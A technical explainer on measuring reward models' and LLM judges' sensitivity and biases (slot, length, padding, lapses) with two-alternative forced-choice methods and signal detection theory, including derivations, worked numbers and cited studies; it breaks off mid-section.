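# Measuring the sensitivity and bias of reward models with forced-choice methods

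## What does it mean to test a reward model like an observer in a perception experiment?

A reward model is a trained network that gives numerical scores to answers to a prompt, with higher scores for preferred answers. Developers use these scores to train other AI models and to choose among their outputs, so a fault in the scoring can pass into the models they train. One way to measure such faults is with forced-choice methods, which come from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates physical quantities to what people perceive. An experimenter presents two stimuli that differ by a known amount, such as two weights, and the observer has to pick one. From many such choices, the experimenter works out how small a difference the observer can detect and in which direction the observer is biased. To test a reward model this way, a tester replaces the weights with written answers whose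 difference in quality is known beforehand, and counts the higher-scored answer as the model's choice.

### Reward models and LLM judges

Most reward models for text are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them in place of human raters, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

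A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that a rater chose and one that the rater rejected. Developers usually start from an existing language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of the text into a single number. Training pushes the score of the chosen answer above the score of the rejected one. It depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. A score of 7 therefore has no meaning by itself.

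The labels also usually record only which answer won, not by how much. Llama 2's developers did use the strength of the preference in training, but according to Lambert, the Llama 3 team dropped this after seeing diminishing improvements. Researchers therefore need to test each reward model to find out whether a larger gap in score goes with a larger gap in quality.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade an answer or to choose between two. Lambert reproduces the judge prompt of MT-Bench, an early benchmark for chat assistants. The prompt contains instructions, the user's question and both answers. The judge has to write a short explanation and then choose assistant A, assistant B or a tie. It is also told to ignore the order and length of the answers, which suggests that the prompt's writers expected both to influence the verdict.

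A reward model that outputs a single score rates each answer separately, and the tester then compares the scores. Unlike an LLM judge that is given both answers at once, such a model cannot favour the answer shown first, because each input contains only one answer.

The literature does not use these names consistently. *RightDiff* (2026) separates generative reward models, which write out a judgment before giving a preference, from prompted judges and scalar reward models. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for legal answers, counts ordinary prompted language models as generative reward models. A result for one kind of system may not hold for another. "Evaluator" is the general term for reward models and LLM judges.

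### An experiment with two weights

Suppose an experimenter hands someone a 200-gram weight and a second weight that is a little heavier or lighter, and asks which is heavier. This is a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC), or forced choice for short, because the person must pick one and can't say they are the same. If people can abstain, the experimenter can mistake their caution for poor perception. For example, a cautious person asked whether a very dim light came on may truthfully say no every time. The same person may reliably name the correct half of the display when made to say whether the light was in the top or the bottom.

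The experimenter repeats the trial with many differences, some obvious and some tiny, and plots how often the person picks the second weight at each difference. The result is usually an S-shaped curve, the psychometric function. When the second weight is much lighter the person almost never picks it, when it is much heavier the person almost always does, and in between the curve climbs. Two readings from this curve do most of the work:

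- The point of subjective equality is the difference at which the person picks either weight half the time. For an unbiased observer it is zero grams.
- The threshold, or just noticeable difference, is the difference at which choices are correct at a stated rate, often 75%.

A threshold is a convention, and sensitivity does not drop suddenly there. In the 1880s, Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow ran randomised experiments with weights and found that differences too small for people to notice consciously still influenced their choices.

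The curve slopes because the same weight feels slightly different from one lift to the next. Sensitivity is the average difference in how heavy the two weights feel, measured in units of this noise. A sensitive observer has a steep curve and a small threshold. The criterion is the felt difference at which the person switches from answering "left" to "right". Somebody who wants strong evidence before saying "right" has a shifted criterion and wrongly answers "left" more often, even though they feel the weights as well as anybody else.

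A person may also favour one hand regardless of what is in it. Swapping the weights between the hands reveals this bias. Similarly, an evaluator may have slot bias, a tendency to choose the answer shown first, or second, whatever its content. Feature bias remains after a swap because it depends on the object, not its position. The classic case is the size-weight illusion, in which people judge the larger of two objects with the same mass to be lighter. *Artificial mental phenomena* (Liang and Acuna, 2019) uses this illusion as its model of a perceptual bias.

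The point of subjective equality measures the size of the illusion. If a large box had to weigh 230 grams to feel as heavy as a small box of 200 grams (the numbers are invented), the bias would be 30 grams. Much of the method's appeal is that it measures bias in the same units as the quantity the observer was supposed to judge.

### The same experiment with two answers

Suppose a prompt asks for a notice to residents about a water shut-off and lists eight facts the notice must contain, including the date, the hours and a telephone number. One answer contains all eight. The tester makes the other by removing two facts from the first, and so knows that the answers differ in quality by two facts. An LLM judge reads both notices and has to pick the better one. A reward model scores each notice, and the tester counts the one with the higher score as the model's choice.

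Repeating this over many prompts, with the gap ranging from no missing facts to several, gives the same kind of curve as the one for weights. Many prompts are needed because a scalar reward model ordinarily gives the same text the same score every time, whereas a person may feel the same weight differently from one lift to the next. The model's variation comes from differences between the texts, since a missing telephone number may lower one notice's score a great deal and another's hardly at all.

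An evaluator with a threshold of two facts picks the more complete notice 75% of the time when the other notice is missing two facts. The tester checks an LLM judge for slot bias by presenting every pair in both orders. The tester checks for feature bias by padding one notice with polite sentences that add no information. If the evaluator still picks the padded notice half the time when it is missing three facts, the point of subjective equality is three facts, which means the padding makes up for three missing facts.

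The comparison with weights is weaker in one respect because the eight facts, unlike grams, may not matter equally to a resident, and some readers may also value courtesy. Somebody has to decide what counts as quality before the test begins, and any bias the test finds is relative to that decision. Liang and Acuna accept a similar limit for social biases, where the experiment can detect a bias but a human judge or some outside check has to determine whether it is objectionable.

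### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Benchmarks for evaluators mostly report accuracy, the share of labelled pairs in which the evaluator prefers the answer with the better label. Accuracy is the main metric of *LegalRewardBench*. For models that read the two answers together, the benchmark also runs each pair in both orders and averages the results. This prevents a favourable order from inflating the score, but the average doesn't show whether a model lost points because of slot bias or because it could not tell the answers apart.

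*Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) reports that the best reward models agree with the labels 94% of the time on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, and 84% of the time on its successor, RewardBench 2. Models with scores like these can still have quite different faults.

A hypothetical benchmark has 100 pairs of answers, 60 with a large difference in quality and 40 with a small one. In half of those 40 pairs, the better answer is the longer one. An insensitive evaluator cannot detect the small differences, so it effectively chooses at random. A length-biased evaluator can detect them when the answers are equally long, but it chooses the longer answer when the lengths differ and the quality gap is small.

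| | Large difference (60 pairs) | Small difference (40 pairs) | Accuracy | Small differences, lengths made equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insensitive evaluator | 60 correct | about 20 correct | about 80% | about half correct |
| Length-biased evaluator | 60 correct | 20 correct | 80% | all correct |

Only the last column distinguishes the two evaluators, and it requires new pairs built for the purpose. The length-biased evaluator's accuracy also depends on the mix of pairs in the benchmark. If the longer answer were better in 30 of the 40 close pairs, the same evaluator's accuracy would rise to 90%. Fixing the insensitive evaluator means improving its ability to discriminate, while fixing the length-biased one means stopping it from rewarding length. The example is realistic, since *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) notes that reward models, like LLM judges, favour longer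 responses.

Accuracy on such pairs also can't show whether a reward model prefers one of two equally good answers, because every pair has a winner. According to *Discretizing Reward Models*, leading reward models are good at separating good answers from bad ones but poor at recognising when two answers are equally good. The paper calls this tendency to give equally good answers different scores oversensitivity.

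An experiment with LLM judges shows that the criterion can shift while the rate of detecting errors stays the same. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five prompted models accept or reject restaurant recommendations that either met all of a user's requirements or violated exactly one. The models could always see the review that revealed the violation, but the recommendations varied in how detailed an account they gave of their own checking. The judges caught over 99% of the bad recommendations with or without an account. In the most susceptible judge, however, the rejection rate for good recommendations rose from 58% to 96% as the accounts grew more detailed.

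Chen and colleagues interpret this as a shift of the criterion towards rejection, concentrated in the three open-weight models. The criterion barely changed in the two frontier models. Detection was so close to its ceiling that the experiment was unlikely to reveal a loss of sensitivity to harder-to-find errors. The experiment also presented one recommendation at a time, with no forced choice, and included no reward models.

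Other summary figures have the same weakness as accuracy. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) compared small language models that were answering trivia questions, so they weren't acting as evaluators either. Llama-3-Instruct scored better than Mistral on the usual measure of calibration, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy. When Cacioli estimated sensitivity and criterion separately, Mistral had the higher sensitivity, meaning its confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones, but it also had a laxer criterion. The size of Mistral's advantage is uncertain, because its sensitivity estimate fell considerably when Cacioli grouped the confidence values differently.

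### Where the method comes from

In an 1860 book that laid the foundations of psychophysics, the German physicist and philosopher Gustav Fechner treated a sensation as a noisy measurement. On this view, noise rather than guessing explains why a person sometimes calls the lighter of two weights heavier, and the rate of these errors shows how far apart the weights are in that person's perception. In 1927 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone extended this reasoning to things that have no physical scale, such as handwriting or opinions about capital punishment, and showed how to use choices between pairs to place them on a scale. Written answers also have no physical scale, so the same method can be applied to them.

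In 1952, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model closely related to Thurstone's. The standard way of training a reward model derives from their model, as Lambert explains. Testing a reward model with forced choices therefore relies on much the same theory of paired choices that its developers assumed when they trained it.

Signal detection theory, developed in the early 1950s, provided a way to separate sensitivity from criterion. It was especially useful when an observer was given one stimulus at a time and answered yes or no. For example, a person in a memory test who is asked whether they have seen each face before, and always says "yes", will recognise all the old faces, but this doesn't show whether their memory is any good.

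By 2018, researchers were using psychologists' methods to test modern AI agents. Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind built *Psychlab*, a simulated psychology laboratory inside a three-dimensional game, where an agent stood before a virtual screen and responded by looking at a target. The agent they studied, UNREAL, had worse visual acuity than people at the same screen resolution, and it learned about large targets faster than about small ones. The team therefore added a simple model of the fovea, the sharp centre of human vision, and the agent then performed better both in the laboratory and in separate games of laser tag.

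Leibo and colleagues also argued for thresholds because they are in the units of the task, whereas an average reward is hard to interpret. Someone who needs an agent that can make out objects of a certain size can tell from its threshold whether it qualifies. The same argument applies equally to evaluators.

In 2019, Liang and Acuna proposed using 2AFC to look for perceptual biases in AI models, an approach they called artificial psychophysics. They tested word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers derived from the words it appears with. They blended a female word and a male word in varying proportions, attached an occupation, and recorded which of the two words the result was closer to. For "electrician", the point of subjective equality was below an even blend, so a blend that was less than half male was enough for a "male" response.

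A single embedding, like a scalar reward model, always responds in the same way, so it provides no noise to measure. Liang and Acuna therefore trained 32 embeddings on resampled Wikipedia text and used the disagreement among them as the noise. Across occupations, the points of subjective equality correlated with the actual share of men at a little under 0.4, whereas an earlier test designed specifically for word associations had reached about 0.9. They argued for 2AFC because its two quantities, the point of subjective equality and the just noticeable difference, describe any system that gives one of two responses.

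## How are sensitivity and bias calculated from forced choices?

Suppose a tester gives an LLM judge many pairs of answers and puts the better answer first in half of them. H is the rate at which the judge chooses the first answer when that answer is better, and F is the rate when that answer is worse. H is much higher than F if the judge can tell the answers apart, and both are high if it strongly favours the first slot. Signal detection theory converts H and F into a measure of sensitivity, d′, and a measure of the criterion, c.

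### The equal-variance model

In this model, each answer gives the evaluator some evidence of its quality, and the amount varies from trial to trial around an average. The average is 0 for worse answers and d′ for better ones. The standard deviation is 1 for both, which is why the model is called "equal-variance". The evaluator subtracts the second answer's evidence from the first's and chooses the first answer if the result is above a cut-off, k. An unbiased evaluator has a k of 0, and one that favours whichever answer comes first has a negative k.

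The difference in evidence averages d′ when the first answer is better and −d′ when it is worse. The variances of two independent quantities add up, so this difference has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and a standard deviation of √2. Therefore:

H = Φ((d′ − k)/√2)

F = Φ((−d′ − k)/√2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, that lies below x. The function z does the reverse and turns a share into a position on the curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Applying z to both equations and then subtracting one from the other leaves only d′, and adding them leaves only k:

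d′ = [z(H) − z(F)]/√2

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

*Signal Detection Theory* (Landy) derives the √2 from geometry. With the evidence from the two slots plotted on two axes, trials with the better answer first centre on the point (d′, 0) and the others on (0, d′), and these points are √2 · d′ apart. The formula for c has no such correction. Because c equals k/√2, its unit is the noise in the difference, whereas the unit of d′ is the noise in a single answer's evidence. *Question about criterion in 2AFC designs* (Gallun, 2013) quotes a standard textbook by Macmillan and Creelman, which omits the correction because nobody can predict an observer's bias in one kind of task from their bias in another.

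Suppose an LLM judge chooses the first answer in 90 of 100 pairs where it is better and in 40 of 100 pairs where it is worse. Then z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.40) is −0.25, which gives a d′ of 1.53/1.41, or about 1.09, and a c of about −0.51. The judge is correct in 90 + 60 = 150 of the 200 pairs, or 75%. An unbiased judge with the same sensitivity would be correct in Φ(1.09/√2) of them, or about 78%, so slot bias lowers this judge's accuracy by about three percentage points. The cut-off k is −0.73, so the judge chooses the second answer only if the evidence for it exceeds the evidence for the first by at least 0.73 units of noise.

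Swapping the order of two answers doesn't change which one a scalar reward model prefers, so F is exactly 1 − H, c is zero, and d′ is √2 · z(accuracy), which is accuracy on another scale. At 75% accuracy, d′ is 0.95. The formulas are more informative if the tester sorts the answers by a feature, such as length, instead of by slot. H can then be the rate at which the model prefers the longer answer when that answer is better, and F the rate when it is worse. A negative c then indicates a bias towards longer answers.

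### What two rates cannot show

A model with two unknowns can always fit the two rates H and F, so a good fit doesn't test whether the model is right. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) makes this point about tasks that present one stimulus at a time, where testing the assumptions requires graded ratings.

They also describe forced choice as suitable only for measuring sensitivity, since the observer compares two stimuli and needs no criterion. In practice, as Landy notes, people often favour one of the two presentations and may also detect a signal better in one position than in the other. Sridharan, Steinmetz and colleagues (2013), in *A mathematical model for distinguishing bias from sensitivity effects*, simulated tasks with several alternatives and showed that ignoring such preferences produces systematically wrong estimates of sensitivity.

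Sridharan and colleagues also describe a strategy that forced choice cannot rule out. An observer who is good at detecting a signal in one location can guess the other location whenever they see nothing in the first. Similarly, an LLM judge could examine only the first answer and choose the second whenever it finds a fault. H and F would look good even though the judge never assessed the second answer.

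A tester who sees only the choices also cannot tell whether a bias toward the first slot comes from a lasting preference or from a habit of breaking ties that way. *The difference model with guessing explains interval bias* (2010) adds an indifference zone to the standard model. When the difference in evidence falls inside this zone, the observer can't tell which stimulus is stronger and has to guess. An evaluator that always chose "first" when guessing would make the same choices as one with a shifted cut-off.

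### Graded differences in quality

H and F pool all the pairs, whether the quality gap is small or large. A fuller model gives the probability of choosing answer A for each combination of quality gap, feature gap and slot:

P(choose A) = λ/2 + (1 − λ) · σ(β·Δq + γ·Δf + b·s)

- Δq is the quality of A minus the quality of B, in whatever unit the tester controls.
- Δf is the difference in some feature, such as length.
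- s is +1 if A comes first and −1 if it comes second.
- λ is the lapse rate, the share of trials on which the evaluator chooses at random whatever the answers contain.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at x = 0.

The tester knows Δq, Δf and s for every trial and finds the values of β, γ, b and λ that make the observed choices most probable.

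In the earlier example of notices about a water shut-off, the evaluator had a threshold of two missing facts, and polite padding made up for three missing facts. Suppose this evaluator is an LLM judge that never lapses and chooses the first of two equally good notices 60% of the time. If Δf is 1 when only A has padding, then β is 0.55, γ is 1.65 and b is 0.41.

| Quantity | How to calculate it | In the example |
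|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 75% correct, without bias or lapses | 1.10/β | 2 facts |
| Slot bias, as the quality that first place is worth | b/β | 0.74 facts |
| Feature bias, as the quality that one unit of the feature is worth | γ/β | 3 facts |
| Point of subjective equality | −(γ·Δf + b·s)/β | A can lack 3.74 more facts than B if it is padded and first, 2.26 if it is padded and second |

The 1.10 is the natural logarithm of 3, because 75% correct means odds of three to one. The coefficients also predict choices for new combinations. If A is complete and plain, and B is padded but lacks two facts, the judge chooses A 46% of the time when A comes first and 28% when it comes second. Without the padding and the slot bias, the figure would be 75%.

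For a biased evaluator, the threshold must be measured from the point of subjective equality, which is the 50% point on the curve. *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator* (2026) fitted a logistic curve to each driver's comparisons of two accelerations, then measured the just noticeable difference from the 50% point up to the 75% point and down to the 25% point. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) took bias from the 50% point and sensitivity from the slope there, for people and image classifiers shown pictures that blend a duck and a rabbit. In the equation above, that slope is (1 − λ)·β/4.

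The feature term measures bias only if the tester knows the quality differences independently. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) proves that comparisons alone cannot separate the quality of an answer from a judge's preference for its presentation. If a judge keeps choosing long answers, those answers may be better or the judge may favor length, and the choices look the same either way. Separating the two requires trusted labels, an explicit assumption, or a test design such as showing the same content in different forms.

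Slot bias is easier to isolate because the tester can swap two answers without changing either. Statisticians have long included presentation order in models of paired comparisons. *DIAL* (2026) applies the idea to LLM judges and credits it to a 1977 paper by Davidson and Beaver.

### Lapses

An evaluator with a lapse rate of 0.04 errs on 2% of even the easiest pairs, since half of its random choices are correct. If the fitted model leaves out lapses, a few errors on easy pairs can flatten the curve and make the evaluator look less sensitive than it is. Lapses also raise the threshold for 75% correct. A rate of 0.04 raises it slightly, from 1.10/β to 1.16/β, and at rates of 0.50 or above the evaluator never gets past 75%.

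Only easy pairs reveal the lapse rate, λ, clearly, because errors on hard pairs may come from the difficulty of the comparison instead. *ALINE* (2025), a machine-learning method that selects the next stimulus in an experiment, learned to choose stimuli near the threshold when estimating threshold and slope, and very easy ones when estimating guessing and lapses. A test set with only hard pairs is therefore a poor basis for estimating λ.

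Slot bias can also be mistaken for lapses. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) fitted a choice model to four LLM judges. Counting all of GPT-4.1 nano's preference for the first position as lapses gave a lapse rate of 0.48, as if the judge had chosen at random nearly half the time. With slot terms in the model, the lapse rates of the four judges were between 0 and 0.07. The distinction matters to users because running each pair in both orders can offset a slot preference but cannot correct for a judge that ignores the answers.

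### The link to Bradley-Terry and Thurstone

The Bradley-Terry model behind reward-model training gives each answer a strength r. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A)/(e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

This is a logistic psychometric function with the score difference on the horizontal axis, a slope coefficient of 1 and no terms for slot, features or lapses. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. If the model holds, a gap of 1.10 points means 75% of raters would prefer the higher-scored answer, and a gap of 2.20 means 90% would.

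The Bradley-Terry curve relates a reward model's scores to the choices of human raters, whereas the curve in a forced-choice test relates known differences in quality to the reward model's own choices. Doubling every score would raise a Bradley-Terry prediction of 75% to 90%, but it would not change the forced-choice curve, because the same answer would still have the higher score in every pair. A reward model's predictions about raters can therefore be overconfident without the model being any less sensitive to quality.

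Thurstone's model uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one. In its simplest form, every item has the same amount of noise, independent of the noise in other items. This is the equal-variance model from the start of this section, and d′ is the distance between two items on Thurstone's scale.

The choice of curve rarely matters, because the normal and logistic curves never differ by more than about one percentage point after rescaling. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (Zhang, 2025) lists both among the usual choices. *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice* (Kornbrot, 2005) gives a logistic counterpart of d′, which is half the difference between the log odds of H and the log odds of F. The log odds of p are ln[p/(1 − p)]. For the judge with an H of 0.90 and an F of 0.40, this counterpart is 1.30, which is the value of β·Δq in the graded model without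 feature differences or lapses. Half the sum of the two log odds is 0.90, which is that model's slot term, b. An unbiased judge with the same sensitivity would be correct 79% of the time under the logistic model, compared with 78% under the normal model.

Independent noise is a more serious assumption. Thurstone's general model allows the noise in two items to be correlated, which is likely for two answers to the same prompt, since an unusual prompt may raise or lower the evidence for both. Shared noise cancels in the comparison. With a correlation of 0.5, the difference has a standard deviation of 1 instead of √2, and an unbiased evaluator whose single-answer d′ is 1.09 would be correct 86% of the time, not 78%. The forced-choice formula still describes how well the evaluator compares answers, but it overstates how well the same evaluator would grade them one at a time.

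### Why different measures rank evaluators differently

Percent correct and d′ can rank evaluators differently when their biases differ. The judge in the example has a d′ of 1.09 and is correct 75% of the time. A second judge with an H of 0.76 and an F of 0.24 has no slot bias and is correct 76% of the time, but its d′ is only 1.00. The second judge is the better choice for someone who will use a single order and accept every verdict, but the first is better if the user can remove its slot bias.

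A third common measure is the area under the ROC curve. For an evaluator that grades one answer at a time, the ROC curve plots the share of good answers it accepts against the share of bad answers it accepts, as the criterion moves from strict to lenient. The area is 0.5 at chance and 1 for perfect separation. Landy proves that it equals the accuracy of an unbiased observer choosing between one good and one bad item, each drawn independently. Under the equal-variance model, the area therefore ranks evaluators in the same order as d′.

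d′ and the area under the curve can disagree when good and bad answers have unequal noise. In an example from Landy, the evidence for signals varies three times as much as the evidence for noise, and the two averages are three units apart. An observer appears to have a d′ of 1 with a cut-off at the lower average, but a d′ of 2 with a cut-off 1.5 units higher. The area is 0.83 in both cases. Kornbrot compared several measures on visual judgments by four people and found the area-based ones the most consistent. Forced choice largely avoids this problem, because every pair contains one better and one worse answer and the difference between them has the same spread in either order.

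A reward model's measured sensitivity also depends on whether the tester compares scores within prompts or across them. Bradley-Terry training depends only on score gaps between answers to the same prompt, so the general level of the scores can vary from prompt to prompt. If a reward model always scores the better answer exactly one point above the worse one, its pairwise accuracy is 100%. But if the level varies across prompts with a standard deviation of three points, and the tester pools all the good answers and all the bad answers, the area under the ROC curve is only about 0.59. Pairwise accuracy is the relevant measure for choosing the best of several answers to a prompt, while the pooled area is relevant for filtering answers to many prompts with a single cut-off.

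### How many trials an estimate takes

Miller (1996), in *The sampling distribution of d'*, tests a standard approximation for the variance of z(p), which is p(1 − p)/(N·φ²). N is the number of trials behind the rate, and φ is the height of the normal curve at z(p). For 100 pairs in each order, this gives 0.029 for z(0.90) and 0.016 for z(0.40), which sum to 0.045. The formula for d′ divides by √2, so the variance of d′ is half that sum, or 0.023, and its standard error is 0.15. The 95% confidence interval for d′ is 1.09 ± 0.29. The interval for c runs from −0.72 to −0.31, which excludes zero, so 200 trials are enough to establish that this judge has a slot bias.

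| Pairs in each order | 95% interval for a d′ of 1.09 |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.50 to 1.68 |
| 100 | 0.79 to 1.38 |
| 400 | 0.94 to 1.23 |

About 100 pairs in each order are enough to estimate roughly how sensitive an evaluator is, but comparing similar evaluators takes far more. Distinguishing the two judges with d′ values of 1.09 and 1.00 would take a little over 2,100 pairs in each order per judge, if each saw different pairs. Giving both judges the same pairs usually lowers the number, because some pairs are hard for both. Adaptive methods can also reduce the number of trials. In simulations in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)*, as few as 25 trials were enough to locate a threshold in a yes/no task.

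Miller found the standard interval quite accurate from 50 to 100 trials per condition, so the first row of the table is the least reliable. Another problem with small samples is that an evaluator may be right on every trial in one order, which makes the rate 1 and z infinite, so the tester has to apply a correction. With eight trials per condition in a yes/no task and a true d′ of 3, Miller calculated an average estimate of 2.64 under one common correction and 5.73 under a more extreme one. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a simple remedy that works reasonably well, which is to add 0.5 to each count of "first" choices and 1 to each number of trials, whether or not a rate is extreme.

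A strong bias also makes d′ less certain. Schwarz (2021), in *The conditional approach to evaluating detection performance*, compares two outcomes of a yes/no task with 14 trials per condition. The d′ values were nearly the same, 1.13 and 1.10, but the standard error was 0.50 for the unbiased observer and 0.61 for one who said "yes" much more readily. Only the unbiased observer's d′ differed significantly from chance.

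### Repeated items

All these intervals assume independent trials. Testers often break this assumption by giving an LLM judge the same pair several times, or by using many pairs from the same prompt. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), for example, reports repeated verdicts from two LLM judges on 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini mostly preferred the first answer on 17 of the questions, a split that could easily be chance, but tests on individual questions found significant slot bias on 24 of the 29 for both judges. Repeated verdicts on a question were evidently much alike, so another verdict on the same question adds less information than a verdict on a new one.

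Trials from the same item can be correlated, so they should be treated as a cluster. If each item contributes m trials to a rate, and the correlation between outcomes within an item is ρ, the variance of the rate is about 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the trials were independent. Suppose the 100 trials in each order came from 20 pairs, each repeated five times, and ρ was 0.5. The variance would triple, and the interval for d′ would widen from 0.79–1.38 to about 0.57–1.60. For a scalar reward model, or an LLM judge that always gives the same verdict on the same input, ρ is 1 and repetition adds no information.

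A tester can also get an interval without estimating ρ by drawing prompts at random with replacement, keeping all the trials of each drawn prompt together, recalculating d′ and c, and repeating this many times. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* resampled prompts this way for its LLM judges. The method also accounts for the correlation between results in the two orders of a pair, which the simple variance formula ignores. An easy pair tends to raise H and lower F together, so treating the two rates as independent can make the interval for d′ too narrow even when no pair appears twice in the same order.

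## Does a learned evaluator have sensitivity and bias as separate properties?

Sensitivity is measured in units of noise, but a scalar reward model lacks the usual trial-to-trial noise. It gives the same answer the same score every time, so it is always right or always wrong on any one pair. If a tester repeated that pair in both orders, H would be 1 and F would be 0, or the reverse, and d′ would be infinite. To get a finite d′, the tester has to let something vary from trial to trial, and the meaning of d′ depends on what varies.

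### Sources of noise

| What varies between trials | What d′ then describes |
|---|---|
| The test pairs | How consistently the evaluator ranks better answers above worse ones in that set of pairs |
| The wording of the prompt | How stable the ranking of a pair is when the same request has different wording |
| Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during scoring | How large the score gap is compared with the effect of small internal disturbances |
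| The training run | How reliably a training recipe produces models that rank the pair correctly |
| Random sampling of an LLM judge's output | How consistently the judge reaches the right verdict at one sampling setting |

Most tests of reward models use a different pair for each trial. *Discretizing Reward Models* writes a score as a linear function of true quality plus a term η, which covers everything else about the answer that affects the score. This term is a fixed function of the prompt and the answer, and another model can learn it. It looks random only to someone who draws many answers without knowing the η of each.

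Suppose a reward model scores the better answer one point higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1.41 points across pairs. If the gaps follow a normal curve, the model is right on 76% of pairs and its d′ is 1.0. Suppose also that half of the variance comes from differences in length unrelated to quality. On a new set of pairs with equal lengths, the standard deviation would be one point, accuracy would be 84% and d′ would be 1.41, although the model is the same. The model's preference for length appeared as noise in the first test, but a tester who had recorded the lengths would have counted it as feature bias. In a deterministic evaluator, "noise" across pairs consists of preferences that the tester has not measured, so whether errors are attributed to low sensitivity or to bias depends partly on which features the tester records.

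Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, found a similar dependence in KR-20, a reliability statistic that measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank a set of responses. Zhu measured a 4.72% error rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge, then simulated judges with that error rate. Changing only how much the responses differed in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. Forced-choice tests avoid part of this problem because the tester knows which answer is better and can see the evaluator's errors. But d′ still depends on the pairs, so it is hard to interpret without a description of them.

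Even a deterministic evaluator can judge the same pair differently when the prompt is reworded. *RMGAP* (2026) measures how consistently reward models rank the same answers under equivalent prompts, and reports this separately from accuracy. *reWordBench* (2025) applies 28 transformations, including paraphrases, to the inputs of RewardBench. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), many general-purpose vision-language models changed their judgment of the same robot behaviour when the instruction was reworded. Two dedicated reward models were much more stable, so results for prompted models may overstate this kind of noise in trained reward models.

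*RewardUQ* (2026) covers several ways to get a spread of scores, including dropout and training several output layers or adapters for the same model. *Discretizing Reward Models* uses dropout to group similar scores. Developers normally turn dropout off when they use a reward model, so a d′ based on it describes disturbed copies of the model. A few reward models add noise in normal use. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) describes an image reward model that adds random noise to its input before scoring. Over ten repeats on each of 1,000 pairs, its choices mostly stayed the same, even at high noise levels.

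Separate training runs add another kind of variation, which Liang and Acuna used as the noise in their tests of word embeddings. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same preference data and found that their scores for the same answer had variances of 3 to 14. Some of this disagreement may not affect choices, because Bradley-Terry training doesn't fix the overall level of the scores. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) found that, across five random seeds, the overall score on RewardBench 2 varied by only about 0.011, but the score on a subset that tests subtle preference differences varied by 0.072. A threshold measured on one trained model may therefore not hold for another trained with the same recipe.

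An LLM judge's verdicts can also vary because it samples its output at random. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable words. At a temperature near zero, it almost always picks the most probable one. Lowering the temperature can therefore make verdicts on a fixed pair more consistent and increase d′ without improving the judge's knowledge of quality. At ordinary temperatures, this noise may be small. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, ran nine language models twice on the same yes-or-no questions at a temperature of 0.7, and the two runs agreed on 93 to 100% of the questions. Most of the variation in their data therefore came from differences between questions.

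### Stated probabilities and observed choices

The Bradley-Terry formula converts a score gap of 1.10 points into a predicted 75% chance that a human rater would prefer the higher-scored answer. The reward model's own choice is always the higher-scored answer, so the 75% can't be used as an observed choice rate. A reward model that scored the better answer 1.10 points higher in every pair would have an accuracy of 100%, but its average predicted probability for the better answer would be 75%.

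*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) shows that a single deterministic reward model cannot reproduce a split among raters. If 75% of raters prefer answer A, a model that always picks A has a squared error of (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625, the lowest such a model can reach. Ensembles of only two to four reward models have lower error because their members can pick different answers. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) instead gives each answer a distribution of scores. A probability calculated from two such distributions is a prediction, and it becomes a choice rate only if someone samples scores from them.

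If an LLM judge gives its verdict as a single word, sampled at a temperature of 1, the word's probability is the rate at which the judge would choose it over many repeats. If the judge instead always outputs the most probable word, its output is the same whether that word has a probability of 55% or 99%.

The discarded probabilities contain useful information. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that the average over all possible judgments was more accurate than the most probable judgment in 92 of 120 cases. Asking for an explanation first made the distribution narrower. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench answers one at a time, an explanation reduced the standard deviation of its judgment from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues always used the most probable explanation, so the smaller figure leaves out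 any variation between explanations. The probability of a verdict after an explanation is therefore the choice rate for that explanation only.

### Temperature changes both sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory predicts that paying people more for correct "yes" answers, or telling them that signals are common, will make them say yes more often without changing how well they tell signals from noise. If the same kind of change altered an evaluator's sensitivity (d′), its sensitivity and criterion would not be separate in the way the theory assumes.

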